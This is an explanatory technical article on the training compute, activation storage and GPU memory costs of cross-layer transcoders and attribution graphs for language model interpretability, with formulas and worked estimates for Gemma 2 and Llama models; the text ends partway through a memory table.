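# The compute cost of cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

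## Background: transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a neural network that researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a form people can read. An attribution graph is a diagram, made using the transcoder, of the steps the model took from a particular prompt to a particular output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's computations in terms of its internal parts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic combined the two in March 2025, and other groups have since rebuilt the method for openly available models. Training the transcoder takes a great deal of computing before anyone can study a prompt. Studying each prompt then takes more computing and a fair amount of human attention.

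### What happens inside a transformer layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, whose length is the model width, d. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP layer, then processes every position separately, through a nonlinearity. If $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream after attention has added its output, the MLP step is

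$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attribution depends on being able to separate this sum into its terms.

The neurons of the MLP layers, each of which computes one number from the residual stream, are difficult to use as units of analysis because most are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that neuron activations are seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell whether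 a given neuron is really firing.

A sparse dictionary avoids both problems. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, often 32 or more times as wide as the vector it reads. Its hidden units are called features, and training keeps the number active at once low, so each feature can specialise. Researchers interpret a feature by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages where the feature is most active.

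Sparse autoencoders, the most common sparse dictionaries, reconstruct their input activations. They give a readable inventory of the features at one location in the model, but they are much less useful for working out how one feature leads to another. Early and later features are separated by whole MLP layers, with thousands of neurons whose responses depend on everything else in the input.

### From per-layer to cross-layer transcoders

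Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed the target. Their transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder weights determine how strongly each feature fires, with a ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder weights determine what each feature adds to the output when it fires. Training minimises the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output, plus a penalty on the total activation. Because each transcoder imitates one MLP layer and writes only to that layer's output, it is now called a per-layer transcoder (PLT).

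Transcoders remove the nonlinear MLP layer from the analysis. At a single token, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues also ran a blind comparison of how readable the features were, using 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample was small and they judged the features themselves, but they found no sign that transcoder features were harder to read.

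An Anthropic team proposed the cross-layer version in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, then built a full method on it. A CLT has a set of features at every layer. They read the residual stream at that layer, $x^{\ell}$, much as before:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The difference from a PLT lies in the decoders. A CLT feature writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

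$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), for example, features from layers one to five jointly reconstruct the fifth MLP output. CLTs are designed this way because many models amplify the same information at layer after layer. Per-layer transcoders need a near-copy of the same feature at each of those layers, while a CLT can often use one feature for all of them. This requires extra decoders, which make up most of a deep CLT's parameters.

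The training loss again has two parts. One is the squared reconstruction error, added up over all layers. The other is a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where the norm covers all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researcher chooses. Since tanh levels off, a strongly active feature incurs little more penalty than a moderately active one, and the term behaves roughly like a count of active features.

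The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model, "18L", and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and an L0 of 88, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an L0 of 235, with both L0 values summed over layers. Fewer than one feature in 100,000 was therefore active on a typical token. Reconstruction was far from perfect, with a normalised error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku.

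### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP layer's output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction, while attention runs as usual. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. The set included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, 50% is too low for a model meant to explain the original. Errors build up from layer to layer because later features take their input from a residual stream that earlier errors have already distorted, and the CLT was not trained on such distorted streams.

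A local replacement model corrects the replacement model's errors on a single prompt. To build one, researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and its normalisation denominators, which the model uses to rescale the residual stream before passing it to a layer. They freeze both as constants. Then, at each layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction and add it back as a fixed error term. On that prompt, the local replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

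The freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. A transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity: the MLP layers, the attention patterns and the normalisation. Transcoder features bridge the first, and the other two are now constants. Between one feature's output and another's input, only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain. So the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

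$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ a fixed weight for that prompt, which one can compute exactly by running backwards through the model from the target. Add up all the effects arriving at a feature and the total is its input before the threshold. The threshold itself is the one nonlinearity left.

A local replacement model can match the original model's output while using different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but they diverged over further layers. Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to a particular token. When Haiku reads about a visit to Aunt Sally and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph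 shows information flowing from the first "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Its method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so it loses linear effects through the MLP layers.

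### A small graph: Dallas, Texas, Austin

An attribution graph records all these effects for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues introduce it with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | Example in the Dallas graph | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The token "Dallas" as it enters the model | None | To features and outputs |
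| Feature | A "Texas" feature active at one token position | From embeddings, errors and earlier features | To later features and outputs |
| Error | What the CLT missed of one MLP output at one position | None | To later features and outputs |
| Output | The model's score for "Austin" as the next token | From embeddings, features and errors | None |

Each edge is a direct effect $A_{s \to t}$ and can be positive or negative. Several features often have nearly the same function, so the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes" and draw the graph between those. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which excite features that push the model to say "Austin". A second path starts from the word "capital", goes through features that promote naming some capital city, and joins the first at "say Austin". The model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that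 does not depend on Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results make it hard to dismiss the Texas step as an artefact of the transcoder, though the full graph is far more complicated than the diagram. The prompt has about ten tokens, so at 235 active features per token, the graph would have over two thousand feature nodes and on the order of a million possible edges between them, which is why researchers prune a graph before they read it.

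### Error nodes and the replacement score

Error nodes mark the parts of a model's computation that an attribution graph can't explain. They influence other nodes but have no inputs, so nothing can be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues call this unexplained computation "dark matter". For example, when they gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal.

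The replacement score measures how serious this is for a given graph. Computing it involves taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges entering each node so that they add up to one. A random walk backwards from the output, choosing each incoming edge with probability equal to its rescaled weight, must end at either a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding, which is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens entirely through features.

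Longer paths lower the replacement score. If every node drew a tenth of its input from error nodes, a path of two edges would avoid them with probability 0.81 and a path of seven with probability 0.48. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives nodes partial credit, measuring the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. For a graph of 18L completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

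The replacement score is computed on a graph that includes the error terms, so a high score does not mean that the replacement model works well by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges replacement by how closely the outputs of the whole replacement model match the original's. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, the score for a hand-made subgraph counts only influence through the features that the user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), so it is not comparable with the score of a full graph.

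### Public tools, and who pays for what

The method was used mainly inside Anthropic for two months. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library, circuit-tracer, and a Neuronpedia page where anyone can generate graphs for small open models. The research group EleutherAI also released a library, and the company Goodfire built an internal version. A joint review by several of these groups, with an opening essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, counted over 7,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia. It also reported that error nodes were in many cases too common to trace the important circuits. Later work has mostly extended the method. Neuronpedia now supports graphs from the OpenMOSS group that add readable attention components, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the replacement model, with its frozen attention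 and error corrections, much as Ameisen and colleagues did.

Public tools let users download a finished transcoder instead of training one. Ameisen and colleagues describe this training as a large amount of up-front compute, done once for each model and spread over all the graphs made with the transcoder afterwards. Users still have to run the computation for each prompt, which grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that this took from seconds to a minute or two for open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders and a cap on the number of features traced. A person then still has to label the features, group them and test the resulting explanation.

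Let T be the cost of training, N the number of prompts studied, g the computing per graph, h the human time per graph, and p the share of graphs that explain something. With everything in the same currency, one useful explanation costs about

$$\frac{T/N + g + h}{p}$$

Lindsey and colleagues estimate p at about a quarter for Haiku but warn that it is hard to determine precisely. At that rate, each success also requires the resources used on three failures on average, or somewhat less if researchers abandon bad graphs early. Studying more prompts reduces only the first term.

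## How many operations training takes, and how they grow with depth and width

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is roughly its parameter count multiplied by the number of training tokens and a small constant. This count is a good basis for comparing CLTs of different sizes because it doesn't depend on hardware or code.

### Counting the parameters

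Let F be the number of features summed over all layers, L the number of layers with an MLP, and d the model width. Every feature has one encoder vector with d entries, so the encoders hold F·d weights.

The number of decoder vectors depends on where a feature sits. In a four-layer model, a first-layer feature writes to all four MLP outputs and so has four decoder vectors. Features in the next layers have three, two and one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is 2.5, and for L layers it is (L+1)/2. The total is therefore

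$$P = F d + F d\,\frac{L+1}{2} = F d\,\frac{L+3}{2}$$

Biases and thresholds add only a few numbers per feature, so the formula ignores them.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source training library, describes one of the larger openly documented CLTs. It was built for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The CLT has 65,536 features per layer, or about 1.05 million in total. Its encoders hold 2.1 billion weights and its decoders 18.3 billion, so it has about 20 billion parameters, compared with roughly one billion in the Llama model.

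Decoders make up (L+1)/(L+3) of a CLT's parameters, or 89% for 16 layers and 93% for 26. A per-layer transcoder needs only one decoder vector per feature, for a total of 2·F·d parameters. With the same number of features, a CLT is (L+3)/4 times as large, or about seven times for a 26-layer model.

Some evidence suggests that CLTs use these extra decoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined two public CLTs and measured how much of each feature's decoder norm goes to layers after the feature's own. For features that don't resemble a single MLP neuron, the share was generally above 80%. Late layers also contained a distinct group of neuron-like features with a share of around half. High shares partly reflect the number of later decoders. If a feature has ten decoder vectors of equal length, about nine tenths of the norm is in later layers whether or not those vectors do anything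 important. Given these measurements, training is unlikely to leave the later decoders near zero, but some of them may still be dispensable.

### From parameters to operations

In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two FLOPs. The backward pass takes about four more: two to compute how the loss depends on the inputs to that weight's layer, and two to compute how it depends on the weight itself. With T now standing for the number of training tokens, the total is

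$$C \approx 6\,P\,T = 3\,F d\,(L+3)\,T$$

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which trains transcoders to capture how fine-tuning a model to reason changed its MLP layers, uses the same accounting. For the Llama example, the formula gives 122 billion FLOPs per token, or $3.7\times10^{19}$ for the 300 million tokens that Draye and colleagues used.

The formula describes dense training, in which the GPU multiplies by every feature's decoder vectors even though almost all the features are zero. Code that skips the zeros can avoid much of this work.

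Six FLOPs per weight is also too many for the encoders. Their inputs are recorded activations of the model, so training doesn't need the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and four FLOPs are enough. For a 26-layer model, this correction lowers the total by about 2%.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the original model and produce the activations, which is about two FLOPs per model parameter per token. For small per-layer transcoders, this can be most of the total. *Transcoder Adapters* estimates that training standard transcoders for a 28-layer model with 7.6 billion parameters, using about 8,000 features per layer and 380 million tokens, takes $9.5\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, about 60% of which is for running the model. A CLT with the same features and tokens would take about $3.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, only a sixth of which would be for running the model. For larger CLTs,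 the share falls to around 1%.

The training objective also affects how much compute training takes. Researchers could train a CLT end to end, rather than fitting it to recorded MLP outputs, by running the whole replacement model and penalising differences between its final output and the original model's. *Transcoder Adapters* combines such a loss with "bridging" losses, which run the network partly with the original layers and partly with the replacements. The full recipe roughly triples the compute needed to train the adapters. Most of the increase comes from passes through the frozen models, which are large compared with the adapters.

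An end-to-end loss adds proportionally little compute for a CLT because the CLT is so much bigger than the model. By the same accounting, a single end-to-end loss would add only about 4% to the FLOPs for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Compute is therefore not the main obstacle to training CLTs this way. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they kept reconstruction error as a proxy.

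### Two estimates for Gemma 2

Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly how much compute it would require to train CLTs on two Gemma 2 models, but they do not report runs that Anthropic carried out. They state the numbers of features and tokens, and *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the models' dimensions, so the formula can be checked against their estimates.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
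| Layers, L | 26 | 42 |
| Width, d | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| CLT features, F | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens, T | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT parameters, P | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| FLOPs from the formula | $4.0\times10^{20}$ | $7.3\times10^{21}$ |
| FLOPs estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | $6.9\times10^{21}$ |
| H100-hours in their estimate | about 210 | about 3,844 |

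The formula gives totals about 5% above both estimates, or 3% to 4% above with the encoder correction. Counting only the decoders gives $3.7\times10^{20}$ and $6.9\times10^{21}$, which are closer still, so the estimates may leave out the encoders. Ameisen and colleagues don't show how they calculated them.

A difference of this size is small compared with the uncertainty in the hours. The estimates assume that each GPU runs at half its peak speed throughout, which is hard to achieve with a network spread over many GPUs. Draye and colleagues' Llama run used nearly seven times as many H100-hours as the formula gives at that speed.

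In late November 2026, renting an H100 cost about 2.95 US dollars an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the smaller CLT would cost about 620 dollars and the larger one about 11,300. Each figure covers one run that goes as planned, but researchers often need several because they can't know in advance which sparsity penalty will give readable features and acceptable reconstruction. *Transcoder Adapters* trained its 7B version at five penalties. Five full runs would cost about 3,100 dollars for the smaller CLT and 57,000 for the larger, assuming no loss of speed.

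Training a CLT for the 9B model takes an estimated 18 times as many operations as training one for the 2B model, although the 9B model has only 3.5 times as many parameters. The larger CLT has 2.5 times as many features, vectors that are 1.56 times as long, 1.55 times as many encoder and decoder vectors per feature, and 3 times as many training tokens. The formula multiplies these factors together, which gives 18.

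### Growth with depth and width

How quickly the number of training operations grows with depth depends on what researchers hold fixed. If they keep the total number of features the same, a deeper model only needs more decoder vectors per feature, so the number of operations grows linearly with depth. Doubling the number of layers from 16 to 32 raises (L+3) from 19 to 35, which makes the CLT 1.8 times as large.

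If they instead keep the number of features per layer fixed at n, the total is F = nL and the parameter count becomes

$$P = n d\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}$$

The CLT's size grows quadratically with depth. Each added layer brings n new features and requires another decoder vector for every feature in the layers below it. Going from 16 layers to 32 makes the CLT 3.7 times as large.

Width works in a similar way. With a fixed number of features, doubling the width doubles the length of every vector and so doubles the cost. But it is common to describe the size of a transcoder by its expansion factor, e, the number of features per layer divided by the width. With a fixed expansion factor, a wider model gets more features as well as longer vectors:

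$$P = e\,d^2\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}$$

Doubling the width then makes the CLT four times as large.

Both Gemma estimates imply an expansion factor of about 33, so they follow this last formula, although Ameisen and colleagues state only the total number of features. Draye and colleagues' Llama CLT has an expansion factor of 32. The two public CLTs in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* are smaller. The CLT for Llama 3.2 1B has 32,768 features per layer, an expansion factor of 16, and about 10 billion parameters. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer, an expansion factor of 7, and about 14 billion parameters.

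It isn't clear whether a fixed total number of features or a fixed number per layer is more realistic for deeper models. If extra layers mostly let a model process the same concepts in more steps, cross-layer features could cover those steps with extra decoders, and the total might not need to rise much. If extra layers let the model compute more kinds of things, the CLT needs new features for them. Released models also tend to get wider as they get deeper, so it is hard to separate the effects of depth and width by comparing them.

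### The size of a CLT relative to its model

In a standard transformer, the attention part of each layer has four matrices of size d by d. The MLP part has a hidden layer four times as wide as the residual stream, and so two matrices with $4d^2$ weights each. Altogether that is $12d^2$ weights per layer, or $12Ld^2$ for the model without its token embeddings. Dividing the CLT's parameters by this gives

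$$\frac{P}{12 L d^2} = \frac{e\,(L+3)}{24}$$

The width cancels out, so the ratio of CLT parameters to model parameters depends only on the expansion factor and the depth. With an expansion factor of 32, a CLT for a 16-layer model has about 25 times as many parameters as the model. For a 100-layer model, the ratio is about 137. If that model had a width of 10,000, it would have 120 billion parameters and its CLT about 16 trillion. For per-layer transcoders, the ratio is a sixth of the expansion factor at any depth, or a little over 5 in this example.

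The formula overstates the ratio of CLT parameters to model parameters for many current models. For the 2-million-feature CLT on Gemma 2 2B, it predicts 40, but the CLT's 67 billion parameters are 26 times the model's 2.6 billion. For the 9B model, it predicts 62, but the actual ratio is 44. Part of the reason is that the formula leaves out embedding parameters, and Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives the 2B model 590 million of them. Gemma 2 also uses gated MLP layers, which have three matrices instead of the standard two, and its layers hold around $15d^2$ weights each.

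### Compared with pretraining

The compute already used to pretrain a model is a natural yardstick for the compute needed to train its CLT. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, which comes to about $3.1\times10^{22}$ and $4.4\times10^{23}$ FLOPs at the same six FLOPs per parameter per token. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT estimates are 1.2% and 1.6% of these totals.

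The percentages are so low because a CLT trains on very little text. The CLT for the 2B model is 26 times as large as the model but trains on only one token for every 2,000 that the model trained on.

These figures leave out the compute used for distillation, in which Google trained both models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. If a 27-billion-parameter teacher ran once over all 8 trillion tokens for the 9B model, that would add $4.4\times10^{23}$ FLOPs and lower the CLT's share to 0.8%.

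The length of pretraining has a much bigger effect. Google deliberately trained these models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, which is the amount that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. *Gemma 2* describes 500 billion tokens as ten times the compute-optimal number for a 2B model, so the optimum is around 50 billion. Pretraining on that many tokens would take about $7.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, and training the same CLT would take nearly half as many. A figure of one or two per cent is therefore reasonable for small models trained for a very long time, but not for every model.

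### Choosing the number of tokens

Researchers have to choose F and T together. In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of features. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the FLOPs. They describe both rules as rough best guesses based on earlier experiments, not precise scaling laws.

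A larger CLT should need more text, because a decoder vector gets a reconstruction signal only on tokens where its feature is active. On average, a feature is active on L0·T/F of the T training tokens, where F is the number of features and L0 is summed over layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained their 10-million-feature CLT for 18L, the small research model, on about 3 billion tokens. At its final L0 of 88, the average feature would be active about 26,000 times. Doubling the number of features would halve that count if the text and L0 stayed the same. Individual features vary widely around the average, since those for common words fire very often, while one for an obscure topic may fire only a handful of times in the whole run.

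The number of tokens per feature varies by about a factor of two. It is about 300 for the largest 18L run and for Draye and colleagues' Llama run, 500 for the Gemma 2 2B estimate and 600 for the 9B estimate. From the 2B to the 9B estimate, tokens rise threefold and features only two and a half times, which doesn't fit the rule that tokens grow slightly more slowly than features. But that rule comes from varying the size of CLTs on one model, and the Gemma estimates are for two different models.

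Once tokens grow with features, the cost of training rises faster than the number of parameters. If T is proportional to F, doubling the features doubles both the size of the CLT and the amount of text, so the cost quadruples. With a fixed expansion factor and τ tokens per feature, the formula for FLOPs becomes

$$C \approx 3\,\tau\,e^2\,d^3\,L^2(L+3)$$

The number of training operations is cubic in width and nearly cubic in depth. Slower growth in tokens would lower both exponents slightly. The table shows how the number of operations rises with depth at a fixed width, relative to a 16-layer model.

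| Layers | Same total features and tokens | Same features per layer, same tokens | Same features per layer, tokens in proportion to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 14 | 56 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 34 | 212 |

If developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's parameters, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and so as $L^2d^4$. The compute for training a CLT, as a fraction of pretraining compute, grows roughly as $L/d$, so it rises with depth and falls with width. The two Gemma models have almost the same proportions, with widths of 89 and 85 times their depths. If larger models keep a similar shape, the fraction should stay roughly constant, provided that the expansion factor and the number of tokens per feature can stay the same too.

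### Choosing the number of features

Nobody knows how many features a model needs, so it is hard to say whether the expansion factor can stay the same. Researchers have no independent count of the concepts a language model uses, so they can only train CLTs of several sizes and look at what is still missing.

On 18L, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features. The replacement model matched the original more often as the CLT grew, reaching 50% with the largest one. More features would probably help further, but how much further is much less certain, since some of the remaining error may come from computations that sparse features can't represent well, however many there are.

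Comparing CLTs of different sizes is also hard, because a CLT can reconstruct MLP outputs better either by learning more specific features or by having more features active on each token (a higher L0). When Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 rose with the number of features unless they increased the sparsity penalty. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because preliminary trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. Someone who judged interpretability differently could choose another target and reach a different conclusion about how many features are enough.

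The answer also depends on what the features are for. The adapters in *Transcoder Adapters* have only about 8,000 features per layer for a model with 7.6 billion parameters, but they represent only what fine-tuning changed. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8. That may be enough to study a simple behaviour that depends on common features, but it may not be enough for one that depends on a rare feature, which a small CLT is less likely to have learned.

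CLTs for the same model can differ greatly in size. The public CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 426,000 features, while Ameisen and colleagues based their estimate on 2 million. The larger CLT has 4.7 times as many parameters and takes about 22 times as much compute to train if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of features.

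## Storing activations and fitting the weights on accelerators

FLOPs measure only arithmetic. To train a CLT, researchers also have to record the original model's activations, fit the CLT in GPU memory, and move data between GPUs quickly enough to keep them busy. These requirements often determine how many GPUs a run needs and how much of their speed it can use.

### How much data each token produces

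A CLT learns from the vectors that enter and leave each MLP layer of the original model. Each token produces 2L of these vectors, with d numbers in each. If every number takes b bytes, then

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2\,L\,d\,b$$

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Storing the input and output of each layer's MLP at two bytes per number takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 131 TB for a billion tokens. This agrees with the figure of over 130 TB that Lindsey and colleagues give for this model.

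The same formula gives 240 TB for the billion tokens in the Gemma 2 2B estimate and 1,800 TB for the 3 billion tokens in the 9B estimate. Ameisen and colleagues used about 16 billion tokens for their largest Haiku CLT. Haiku's dimensions aren't public, but if they were the same as Gemma 2 9B's, the activations would take up 9,600 TB.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so researchers can train CLTs of several sizes on the same stored data. Storage still tends to grow with the size of the CLT, because larger CLTs train on more text.

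For 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report a cache of about 20 TB, which compression reduces to about 4 TB. The formula gives 39 TB before compression. Most likely, their figure includes only one of the two vectors per layer, since one vector per layer at two bytes per number comes to 19.7 TB. But both vectors at one byte per number would give the same total. If their figure does include only one vector per layer, a complete compressed cache would take about 8 TB. The compression stores each number with fewer bits, which shrinks the cache by a factor of four to eight, according to their library's documentation.

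Storing activations at higher precision takes more space. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models and kept all activations in 32-bit precision. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in one layer took up about 100 TiB. The whole project used about 20 PiB.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of data for a suite with over a trillion parameters. The suite includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists CLTs for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, so the CLTs account for only a small part of the 110 petabytes.

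### Caching the activations or computing them during training

Researchers can write the activations to disk before training or compute them during training. Ameisen and colleagues load theirs from a distributed file system. Draye and colleagues also cache theirs first, and recommend splitting the caching among many independent jobs before training on a single server with several GPUs.

The main advantage of a cache is that it can be reused. Someone who trains five CLTs with different sparsity penalties runs the original model once instead of five times. A cache also keeps the original model from taking up memory on the GPUs that train the CLT.

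Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. This may not hold for CLTs. An autoencoder uses one vector per token, but regenerating that vector at a late layer means running most of the model. The same run supplies all the vectors a CLT needs, which is 52 per token for a 26-layer model. Storing activations for a CLT therefore costs far more than for an autoencoder, but regenerating them costs about the same.

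Running Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens takes about $5\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, or three H100-hours at half of peak speed, which costs about nine dollars at a rental price of 2.95 dollars an hour. Keeping 240 TB of activations on disk for several weeks would almost certainly cost more. The cost of regenerating activations therefore isn't a strong reason to build a cache for a model of this size, though a cache can still be worthwhile for a group that already owns the disks or plans many runs.

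Lindsey and colleagues point out that caching all the activations in the cloud works only if the GPUs are there too, since cloud providers charge heavily for moving data out. They suggest that most researchers use a smaller buffer of activations and refill it from the original model whenever it runs low. *Cross-Layer Coding*, another open library for training CLTs, can read activations from local storage or stream them from a server.

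EleutherAI's library, clt-training, doesn't use a buffer. It runs the original model during training and can compute the gradients for one layer's transcoder before the model reaches the next layer. This saves memory and simplifies the code. It also makes end-to-end losses easier to add, because the original model is already running. The main drawback is that the library can't shuffle the activations.

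Reading from disk can also slow training. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 GiB per second to train a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data, so they built servers that read the data once and shared it among several training jobs. A CLT does more arithmetic per token but also needs every layer's vectors. At half of peak speed, eight H100s training the Llama CLT would process about 33,000 tokens per second, which requires reading 4.3 GB of uncompressed activations per second. Fivefold compression would reduce this to under 1 GB per second, so compression can help even when disk space is plentiful.

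### Whether shuffling matters

Tokens from one document tend to activate many of the same features, so a batch of consecutive tokens can be a poor sample of the model's activations. Researchers usually shuffle the activations so that each batch mixes tokens from many documents.

Researchers disagree about how much shuffling the tokens helps. Ameisen and colleagues found that leaving them unshuffled made results significantly worse, although they suspected that a partial shuffle would work as well as a full one. Lindsey and colleagues found that training without any shuffling was less stable but had minimal impact on the final result.

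Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. A batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens contains only four passages of 1,024 tokens, while a batch of 65,536 contains 64 and is fairly mixed even without shuffling. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling may matter less with large batches, but nobody has published a comparison for a CLT that varies both batch size and shuffling.

A partial shuffle is a reasonable compromise. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million and guessed that a perfect shuffle would help little more, but they didn't test this systematically. A million activations from a single location in Gemma 2 9B take up 14 GB. A CLT needs activations from all the layers at once, so a buffer of a million tokens takes up 131 GB for Llama 3.2 1B and 602 GB for Gemma 2 9B, even at half the precision. Neither buffer would fit on one GPU, so it has to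 be kept in the server's main memory or on disk.

### Memory for the weights and the optimiser

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and training needs several numbers for each of the CLT's parameters. These include the weight itself and its gradient, which measures how a change in the weight would affect the loss. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares.

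Storing 16-bit weights and gradients and Adam's two 32-bit averages takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter, two thirds of it for the averages. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) notes that for an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, the averages occupy 64 GB, about 80% of an H100's memory.

The table shows how much memory the CLTs in the two Gemma 2 estimates, with 67 billion and 403 billion parameters, need under different settings, excluding activations.

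| Numbers kept for each parameter | Bytes per parameter | CLT for Gemma 2 2B | CLT for Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
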